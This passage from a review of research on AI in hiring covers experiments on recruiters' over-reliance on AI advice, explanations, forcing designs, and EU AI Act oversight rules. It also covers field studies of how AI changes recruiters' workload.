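The HR employees also rejected too much good advice. Out of 100 recommendations, they would have caught 14 of the 25 errors but overturned 21 of the 75 correct recommendations, leaving 67 or 68 correct decisions, compared with 75 if they had followed every recommendation. Like Dell'Acqua's recruiters, they put in effort but did not distinguish good advice from bad well enough for the effort to help.

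People who followed wrong advice rated its quality about as highly as people who followed correct advice, so they apparently had not noticed the mistake. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the recommendation acted as an anchor, a starting point that drew people's attention to evidence in its favour. This can happen with any advice, whether it comes from an AI or a person. In the first two experiments, half of the people who received advice believed that it came from a human colleague, and among the HR employees this made no significant difference. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes another experiment in which recruiters trusted human experts' recommendations more than an AI's, although people who trust an adviser less do not necessarily follow the advice less often.

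The experiments had no real consequences for anyone, and participants had to apply the criteria more strictly than most recruiters would. Both may have affected how carefully participants read.

### Why explanations did not remove the harm

In the last three experiments, Cecil and colleagues tested whether an explanation would help people notice wrong advice. In Experiments 2a and 2b, software appeared to shade the words in the résumé that had mattered most to its recommendation. In Experiment 2c, a bar for each criterion showed how fully the applicant met it. The bar was green if the applicant met the criterion completely and red if not.

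Neither kind of explanation significantly reduced the harm from wrong advice. In Experiment 2a, people who received advice with shaded résumés were right 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 70.6 percent for people without advice. People who received advice without shading did almost as well, at 73.7 percent.

One likely reason is that shading leaves most of the checking to the recruiter. It shows that the software gave weight to a job title, but she still has to decide whether the job meets the criterion. Some participants also found the shading overwhelming. The bars are easier to read and can expose an inconsistency, for example if every bar is green but the recommendation is "unsuitable". But if the bars repeat the software's mistake, she has to go back to the résumé.

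Participants who saw the bars with wrong advice were also more confident than participants without advice. Cecil and colleagues suggest that some people had spotted the error and felt surer about overruling it. But the bars did not significantly improve accuracy, so they may also have reassured people who were wrong.

The researchers also considered whether people were too overloaded to use the explanations. They allowed 60 seconds per résumé in Experiment 2a and set no limit in Experiment 2b. Wrong advice reduced correct decisions by 9.5 points with the limit and 10.6 points without it. Time pressure is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although the two experiments had different participants and the one without a limit was small.

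### Warnings, responsibility and matching scores

*Check the box!* (2023) tested whether instructions and screen design can make people check more. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used a recruiting dashboard to fill two posts: head of a marketing department and manager of a psychosocial facility. For each post, they had up to ten minutes to choose and rank the best five of ten applicants.

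The dashboard rated three of the ten applicants wrongly. It overrated two who did not meet an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". The opening page showed only the ratings and a few keywords, so participants had to open the profiles to find the mistakes.

All participants received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the relevant information. Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. Half the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

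| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, marketing post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of 5, marketing post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, facility post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking. For the marketing post, participants who read the warning opened nearly twice as many detail pages as those given basic instructions. For the facility post, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the basic-instructions group. They did not make significantly more correct choices, but they rated their decisions significantly higher. Recruiters asked by an employer whether such a warning had helped could therefore overestimate its benefit.

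The responsibility notice made people feel more responsible, but it did not significantly change how much they checked or how well they chose. The researchers suggest that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them. A notice might therefore have more effect at work, though it might have less if recruiters see it every day.

Separate ratings did not lead to better choices than a single score. The abstract still recommends both warnings and less condensed data to improve decisions, which goes beyond these results. The experiment may have missed a real benefit, since all the groups averaged more than four correct choices out of five and had little room to improve. With about 31 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly half a correct choice or more.

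People who checked profiles more tended to make more correct choices, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.49. But participants decided how much to check, and careful people may both read more and judge better. The warning is a better test of cause and effect because the researchers assigned it at random. It increased checking without a clear gain in accuracy.

*The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024, *Business Process Management Journal*) appears to analyse the same experiment, because the participants, posts and planted errors match. It adds detail about how people searched but does not independently confirm the results.

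Malin and colleagues examined 186 click records, two for each participant. In 31 of them, the participant had not opened a single profile, and all 31 selections contained errors. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the participants could have opened the evidence with a click. In the other 155 records, people who divided their attention evenly between applicants tended to choose better than those who concentrated on a few. The statistical model, which also included gender, instructions and type of display, explained only 11 percent of the variation in the quality of selections.

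Participants paid the most attention to the top-ranked applicant, whom 36 people viewed most in the first task and 20 in the second. Malin and colleagues recommend showing applicants unranked or in random order. Their advice is plausible, but no group in the experiment used an unranked list. People may start at the top of any list and spend extra time on the first profile while they learn the software, which could partly explain why the number fell in the second task.

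### Biased advice with no visible error

Each planted error on the dashboard was visible in an applicant's profile, but bias can be harder to find. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people use simulated AI systems to screen equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 occupations. Some of the systems favored applicants of particular races. Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its suggestions about 90 percent of the time, HR Dive reports.

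All the applicants were qualified, so reading the résumés more carefully would not have revealed a mistake in any one recommendation. The bias was in the pattern across recommendations. A recruiter who checks one applicant at a time may therefore put in a lot of effort and still approve a discriminatory shortlist.

Telling people about the bias may not be enough either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

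Participants followed both systems equally often, 55 percent of the time according to Gaudeul and colleagues. Someone who ignored the AI would agree with it about half the time by chance, and more often if she shared its preferences, so this is far from blind obedience. But the disclosure did not make people follow the discriminatory system less. They learned from it that the system was biased, but not which recommendations to reject, and in later interviews and workshops participants asked for better guidance on when to override the system.

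### Whether workload causes over-reliance

Over-reliance could result from either a high or a low workload. An overloaded recruiter with 100 résumés and one afternoon may want to check the recommendations but lack the time or attention. A disengaged recruiter could check them but sees too little reason to, perhaps because the system is usually right and nobody tells her about its mistakes. The overloaded recruiter would probably report a higher workload on the NASA-TLX, yet both might accept the same wrong recommendation. Having fewer résumés to review would help the overloaded recruiter but might not help the disengaged one.

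In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied difficulty and motivation. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. The researchers argue that people weigh the mental effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer.

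When participants saw only the suggestion, they followed wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Because the researchers controlled the size of the maze, this is good evidence that a more demanding task can cause over-reliance. In another study, participants solving large mazes followed wrong suggestions less often when the bonus for each correct answer was 50 cents rather than 1 cent. A bonus cannot increase a person's mental capacity, so at least some of the over-reliance in large mazes came from unwillingness to check the suggestions.

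These results fit disengagement better than overload in the strict sense. Checking takes more effort in a large maze, but a person who is motivated enough can still do it. A recruiter with more résumés than she can read in the time available may not be able to check them all, however large the bonus.

Other studies give weaker evidence about cause and effect. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which people used AI to find healthier ingredients for meals, participants who rated the task as harder did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. People who found the task easy may have been copying the AI's answer. But the higher ratings could also have resulted from noticing that the AI was wrong, which makes a task harder. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measures mental demand, effort and frustration only after the whole task, so its ratings cannot show whether a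 high load came before a mistake. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were faster with the better of two imperfect AIs, possibly because they were disengaged, but he varied the AI's quality, not the workload.

Workload can also make people take less advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which people accepted fewer AI recommendations when these were harder to process. It argues that part of the burden on people who see themselves as experts comes from repeatedly judging whether to trust the system. The effect of workload may therefore depend on its source. Having many résumés to review makes the recommendation an attractive shortcut, but recruiters may find it easier to ignore a complicated recommendation and decide alone.

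A hiring experiment could test both overload and disengagement as causes of over-reliance. Researchers could give all recruiters the same wrong recommendations, ask a random half to remember a long number while screening, and offer a random half of each group a large bonus for accuracy. If remembering the number made recruiters follow more wrong advice even with the bonus, this would point to overload. If the bonus greatly reduced over-reliance even among recruiters with nothing to remember, disengagement would be the more likely cause.

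### Making people think before they see the advice

Some designers try to reduce over-reliance by adding effort. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. Examples from medicine include checklists and a pause before a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* tested three such designs with AI advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the cases because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. In one forcing design, people decided first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the advice and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a note about how certain the AI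 was. The results below come from 199 people and cover only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Over-reliance clearly fell when people were forced to think, but they still did much worse on these questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy rose by only one point. It would have risen by almost five if people had caught the extra errors without doing worse on other questions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, correct answers fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent. Like the less discerning recruiter in the invented example, people caught more errors but also rejected more good advice. An employer might still accept this trade if the errors people caught were more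 harmful than the ones they added.

Users rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but did not rate the task as more difficult. They were slightly less willing to use the forcing designs often, but the difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the systems they liked and trusted least. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a hiring tool encourages checking.

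On the complete task, which included choosing the replacement, the forcing designs helped people deal with wrong advice only if they enjoyed demanding thinking. These people liked the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice.

Forcing designs do not always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants, particularly those who did not enjoy demanding thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, warns that forcing designs that disrupt people too much can raise their mental workload, worsen their performance or reduce their trust.

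A recruiter could record her own decision and a reason for it before seeing the tool's recommendation. This would preserve an independent judgement, but she would have to assess every applicant herself and then resolve each disagreement with the tool. Because this would save her little or no effort, an employer might reserve the procedure for a random sample of applicants or for decisions where a mistake would be especially serious.

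A prompt to reflect at the start takes less time. According to HR Dive, bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment fell by 13 percent among participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures automatic associations with social groups. The test may have made them more alert to a pattern in their choices, though it did not help them find an error in a résumé.

### Making errors cheaper to find

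Designers can also reduce the effort of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this by drawing the AI's proposed route on the maze, so participants could follow the line instead of solving the maze themselves. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

The line did not significantly reduce over-reliance in small or medium mazes, but it did in large ones, where it saved the most work. A written version of the same route, with instructions such as "left, up, right", was no better than the suggestion alone. The written route contained enough information to reveal the error, but people had to trace the steps through the maze to find it.

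An even clearer version turned the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who used it followed a wrong suggestion. The group was very small, but the result shows that people can reject bad advice with little effort if the error is obvious. The 76 people in a further study valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

This helps explain why shaded résumés did not help in the hiring experiments, since participants still had to do most of the checking themselves. In Sun and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, checking took little effort because the evidence was on the same screen, which may also be why wrong advice did no measurable harm to accuracy.

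A hiring tool could show the exact line of the résumé behind each judgement. In *Check the box!*, a message such as "no degree found" next to the word "Magister" would have made the mistake easy to see. This works best for facts such as qualifications and dates. No line of a résumé can settle whether someone "lacks leadership potential", and a quotation cannot show what the software left out. Quotations are also less useful to a disengaged recruiter who does not look at them.

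### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. Gaudeul and colleagues describe its purpose as preventing and minimising risks to fundamental rights. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. They must be able to disregard or reverse a recommendation, decide not to use the system, and stop it.

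These obligations will apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. Providers and employers must already support the AI literacy of staff who use these systems, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). EU data protection law also gives applicants a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing.

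Article 14 mainly concerns what overseers are able to do and does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch. An employer could therefore train recruiters about automation bias and give them an override button, and the recruiters could still approve wrong recommendations. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concludes from the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

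Employers could plant errors to test how well their recruiters check the software's advice. *Check the box!* suggests programming deliberate mistakes into recruiting software and pointing them out when recruiters miss them. Employers would have to use invented applicants, so that nobody loses a job because of a test, and include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. They could then count how many errors recruiters catch and how many correct recommendations recruiters overturn.

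## What interviews, surveys and company data show about recruiters at work

An AI tool can reduce the time a recruiter spends on each candidate and still leave her with more work in total. Suppose she spends two minutes on each of 100 applications, or 200 minutes in total. A tool that summarises applications then cuts her time to one minute each. But AI also makes applying easier, and her next vacancy attracts 250 applications, which take her 250 minutes.

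total time = number of applications × time per application + time spent operating and correcting the tool

If AI halves the time a recruiter spends on each application but the number of applications doubles, she saves no time overall, and she loses time if she also has to correct the AI's summaries. Most experiments cannot show this because the researchers fix the number of applications, as Dell'Acqua did. *Better Together* likewise calculates recruiters' hours for a fixed number of places to fill. Evidence about total work therefore has to come from workplaces, where researchers usually have less control over who uses AI and for what.

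### Where recruiters say they save time

Surati and colleagues held their 22 interviews, each about an hour long, between September and December 2025. Most of the recruiters used ChatGPT, often alongside specialised hiring software.

Participants described saving time mainly on writing, note-taking and organising information. One director of recruitment had Google's Gemini transcribe his team's conversations with hiring managers and turn them into interview questions and scoring rubrics. Others used software that took notes during interviews and summarised the answers. A recruiter who hired for technical jobs asked an AI to explain unfamiliar technologies in plain words before she spoke to candidates. One participant claimed that AI saved 60 percent of the day. If AI saved that much time on every task, the recruiter could handle 2.5 times as many candidates before the total work returned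 to its original level.

Recruiters had expected similar savings two years earlier. For *Hiring Tomorrow's Talents*, Banh, Rex and colleagues interviewed 13 human resources staff at five companies between August 2023 and January 2024. The staff thought generative AI would help most with routine work such as job advertisements and messages to applicants. Some worried that the costs would move to IT departments and AI development.

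The recruiters in the later interviews described extra work within recruiting itself. One company had started training every new team member to use its bots. A recruiter who used AI on the first large batch of applicants still ran her own keyword searches because they found better candidates. Another sometimes gave up on ChatGPT when it produced poor searches, but often tried it again later.

Mistakes also made work for other people. The director who used Gemini said his team had once adopted an AI-written rubric without noticing that its seventh item did not belong, which led to inappropriate rankings. Another recruiter described colleagues who used AI to improve candidates' résumés before sending them to employers. The candidates then did not match their résumés in the interview. This saved the colleagues time but wasted some of the hiring managers' time, so asking only a tool's users can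 overstate its benefit to the organisation.

Surati and colleagues conclude that the overall gains were marginal. Several participants gave examples of extra work, but nearly all the quotations about the lack of wider benefits come from one recruiter. She said that nobody's numbers had "gone through the roof" and that no company had quadrupled its placements, which is a demanding standard. Placements also depend on how many jobs employers want to fill, so a tool could save every recruiter an hour a day without increasing placements.

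### Control over decisions

Most participants said they alone made the hiring decisions, but their descriptions of everyday work suggest that AI had more influence than that. One recruiter compared her company's screening tool to a filter that kept her from wasting time, and said she did not have to double-check the candidates it removed. Another passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. The director who used Gemini insisted that his team made no real hiring decisions with AI, but he also said Gemini's rubrics and questions needed little further work.

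Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the criteria and information that recruiters use to make decisions. When software selects the candidates and writes the rubric, a recruiter still chooses between those candidates, but she may underestimate how much thinking she has handed over. Deciding what makes a good accountant is probably harder than reading one accountant's résumé, yet participants tended to describe AI's part in such work as organising information. Recruiters who save effort by not reading transcripts or checking filters also risk relying too much on AI.

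Some recruiters worried about losing skills, or never acquiring them. One with a year of experience was trying to become less dependent on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. The recruiter who had AI explain technologies to her admitted that she would learn more from proper training. If recruiters do lose skills, unaided work will take up more of their capacity than it used to, so the tool will seem to save more effort in later workload measurements than it did when they first got it.

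Interviews like these can reveal tasks that researchers would not have thought to measure, such as checking whether an applicant exists. The researchers also asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire, which is easier to remember accurately than a typical week. But the interviews cannot show how common any experience is. The researchers contacted 560 people through LinkedIn, and 19 took part. Participants had to have used generative AI in hiring, so the sample excludes recruiters who had never adopted it. Three participants withheld details because of company policy, and others may have described their use of AI as more careful than it was. Nobody timed the participants' work with and without the tools.

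### How recruiters share a search with a recommender

Company logs don't rely on recruiters' memories. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers analysed 27 months of logs from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a Jobindex recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable candidates and contacts them. Since 2023, software has first shown recruiters 100 recommended candidates, whom they can examine or skip to start their own search.

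Recruiters examined the recommendations for 37,070 of the 58,765 vacancies, or 63 percent. For the average vacancy, they saw short entries for about 106 CVs, opened 24 and contacted 23 people. The medians were 16 CVs opened and 21 people contacted, so for some vacancies recruiters must have contacted people whose CVs they had not opened. The short entries show a candidate's current role, education and skills, which may be enough for a recruiter to invite that person to apply.

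The study was mainly about gender fairness, but its results also allow a rough estimate of how many of the candidates recruiters contacted came from the recommender's list. Kaya and Bogers compared the rates at which recruiters contacted women and men, with a ratio of 1 meaning equal rates. When recruiters had examined the recommendations, the ratio was 0.791 for candidates they contacted from the list, 0.876 for candidates they found in their own searches afterwards, and 0.854 for both groups together. The combined ratio implies that only about a quarter of the people contacted came from the list. This estimate is approximate because the ratios are monthly averages, but it suggests that the recommender added a source of candidates without replacing the recruiter's own search.

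Recruiters also seem to have made their own choices within the list. If they had simply contacted the highest-ranked candidates, the ratio would have been 0.710 instead of 0.791.

None of this shows whether the recommendations saved effort. A good list could shorten the later search, or the recruiter could spend ten minutes on the list and then search as long as before. Kaya and Bogers did not measure time or workload. Even if they had, comparing vacancies where recruiters used the list with those where they did not could mislead, because recruiters chose when to use it, often according to how difficult the job seemed. If they used it mainly for difficult jobs, the recommendations would appear to slow them down. Jobindex also tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, so a drop in average time could come from that instruction.

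### When AI conducts the interview

Jabarian and Henkel assigned applicants to interviewers at random, so their field experiment in the Philippines gives stronger evidence of what changes when software takes over a whole task. The recruiters worked for PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff for other firms.

| Task | With a human interviewer | With an AI interviewer |
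|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Depends on when a recruiter is free | Possible at any time |
| Asking the questions | Recruiter | AI voice agent |
| Testing language and analytical skills | Standardised test | Standardised test |
| Reviewing the interview and test scores | The recruiter who held the interview | A recruiter who was not there |
| Scoring the interview and deciding on an offer | Recruiter | Recruiter |

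The AI took over the conversation, which lasts 10 to 20 minutes when a recruiter conducts a full interview. But the recruiter then has to review the AI interview to learn what the applicant said, which she would already know if she had held the interview herself. The median AI interview lasted 9.6 minutes, so she saves little time if she listens to all of it, but a lot if she reads the transcript in three minutes.

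The AI may also have left recruiters with more applicants to assess afterwards. Recruiters ended about 25 percent of their interviews because the applicant proved unsuitable, while the AI ended 7 percent for that reason. A more thorough interview also gives the reviewer better information but more to read, and half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' own.

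Jabarian and Henkel measured how many days each step took. Among people who applied remotely and were eventually hired, the median time from the interview to the offer decision was 6.69 days with the AI and 2.58 days with a recruiter. They conclude that recruiters took longer to review AI interviews, which cancelled out the time saved in scheduling. But these figures include any time an interview spent waiting for review, so they don't show that each review took more work. The company assigned about three times as many applicants to the AI as to recruiters, and the AI could interview them at any hour, so a queue could have formed even if every review was quick.

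The paper's cost estimates do not settle the matter either, because they compare the cost of a recruiter's interviewing with the price of the AI and leave out any difference in reviewing time. With low wages, as in the Philippines, and the cheapest AI, the saving is $1.18 per interview. Extra reviewing that cost $1.18 per AI interview would cancel it.

In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. But the new division of labour may have made recruiters' work less pleasant. *AI on the Job*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian works, describes interviewing as a rewarding part of a recruiter's job and predicts that recruiters will need new skills in evaluating the process. Recruiters who read transcripts instead of talking to candidates could find their days more tiring even if they have less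 to do.

PSG surveyed 173 of its recruiters after the experiment. Of these, 68 percent expected AI to have a major impact on them personally, but only 12 percent expected the impact to be mostly good. Employees may be cautious when their employer asks about an AI interviewer it is already using, so the true share of pessimists could be higher. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study ended. According to the paper, the company had no role in the analysis.

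### Which kinds of support recruiters prefer

Independent researchers Czernietzki, Westmattelmann and Foege (2026) found a similar ambivalence in *AI no matter what?*, for which they interviewed 15 recruiters about using AI to select staff. The recruiters weighed benefits such as efficiency and more consistent decisions against risks such as the loss of human judgement and uncertainty over who is accountable. Their trust depended heavily on whether they could understand how a system reached its recommendations.

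*What shapes recruiters' attitude toward AI systems in personnel selection?*, the University of Münster's summary of the study, reports that recruiters were most positive about AI that handles standardised tasks or supports human decisions. They were more critical of AI that makes complex assessments and of fully automated selection. The study's fifteen interviews can show why recruiters hold these views, but not how common the views are.

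These preferences may limit how much effort AI can save. Standardised tasks, such as sending invitations, take time but little thought. Complex assessment probably takes the most thought, and recruiters want to keep doing it themselves. If they also want to understand each recommendation before they trust it, they have to read the explanation as well as the application. A recruiter may reasonably prefer this arrangement, even if it does not make her work easier, because it protects applicants or her own job.

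### Whether AI-written applications create more work

Several recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed said AI had brought them more applications, many of them irrelevant. One wondered why a salesperson would apply for a job as a content editor. She thought applicants used to rule themselves out when they read the requirements, and that AI tools now apply on their behalf without ruling anyone out. Some recruiters adopted AI filters in response. This gave applicants more reason to tailor their résumés to the filters and recruiters more reason to distrust the results.

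Polished applications can also take longer to assess. A résumé that matches every requirement used to be a good sign, but recruiters said it now makes them suspicious. One said that when a candidate looks perfect, she has to dig into the person's experience. Another said investigating whether an applicant is real is a "time suck."

Suppose the recruiter with 250 applications becomes suspicious of 50 and spends three more minutes on each. This adds 150 minutes and brings her total to 400, twice what she needed before anyone used AI. If she instead rejects the 50 at a glance, she saves about 50 minutes and is back at roughly 200. Some recruiters described shortcuts like this, such as treating bold type as a warning sign. The shortcut reduces her effort, but she may reject honest applicants who only used AI to improve their wording.

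These accounts make the problem plausible but do not show how large it is, because none of the recruiters gave counts of applications before and after AI tools became common. Application volumes were also high before ChatGPT. Banh and colleagues cite earlier research that attributed a steep rise in applications per job to the internet, and a 2017 report that Google received 140 times as many applications as it had openings.

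Platform data can also mislead if they show only that numbers have risen. Jabarian and Henkel expected about 27,000 applications in their experiment, based on the company's earlier data, but it included 67,056, nearly 2.5 times as many. That is the same growth as in the invented example. However, they had warned in advance that the number would depend on outside factors such as demand from PSG's clients, and they do not attribute the difference to AI-written applications. A convincing study would compare applications per vacancy for similar jobs over several years, and record how many applicants used AI and how long recruiters spent on each.

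*Why Voice AI is the most transformative technology to hit hiring*, an article from the hiring software company Greenhouse, cites a 2026 report in which only 21 percent of recruiters were not worried about missing qualified candidates. The article argues that AI has made polished applications effortless and that spoken AI interviews are a better way to judge people, a conclusion in which Greenhouse has a commercial interest. The figure measures worry, which recruiters could have felt about any filter. It does not show how many applications they receive or how much checking they do.

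### Which parts of the job shrink and which grow

| Part of the job | Change with AI | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions, rubrics and messages | Shrinks | Interviews by Surati and colleagues |
| Taking notes and summarising interviews | Shrinks | Interviews by Surati and colleagues |
| Conducting first interviews | Moves to the AI | Field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel |
| Searching for candidates | Continues, often after a look at recommendations | Logs in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* |
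| Reviewing interviews that the recruiter did not conduct | Grows | Field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel |
| Instructing the AI and correcting its output | Grows | Interviews by Surati and colleagues |
| Checking whether applicants are real and as qualified as they seem | Grows by an unknown amount | Interviews by Surati and colleagues |

The tasks that shrink mostly involve producing or collecting information, and those that grow mostly involve checking it. Other office workers have reported a similar pattern. The evidence is strongest for interviewing, because the company decided at random who would interview each applicant. It is weakest for fraud and exaggeration, where the only evidence is recruiters' impressions.

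The hours saved and added do not measure changes in mental workload. A recruiter may have to take notes while she listens, judges the answers and plans her next question. Software that takes the notes could lower her workload considerably without shortening the interview. Checking whether a candidate's former employer exists may take ten minutes but little thought.

None of these researchers measured workload directly. The recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues described time and frustration from memory, and the Jobindex logs contain only what recruiters viewed and opened and whom they contacted. The closest attempt is a question in PSG's survey about how easy AI interviews were to evaluate "in terms of time and effort", compared with interviews the recruiters had conducted themselves. The question combines time and effort, so a recruiter who found the reviews quick but tiring would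 not know what to choose. It also leaves out the effort of conducting the interview, which the AI took over.

An employer could get better evidence by introducing a tool in randomly chosen teams and having all recruiters complete a short NASA-TLX after each type of task for several weeks. If the employer also recorded the time spent on each task and the number of applicants, it could tell whether a lower load per candidate also made the working day less demanding.
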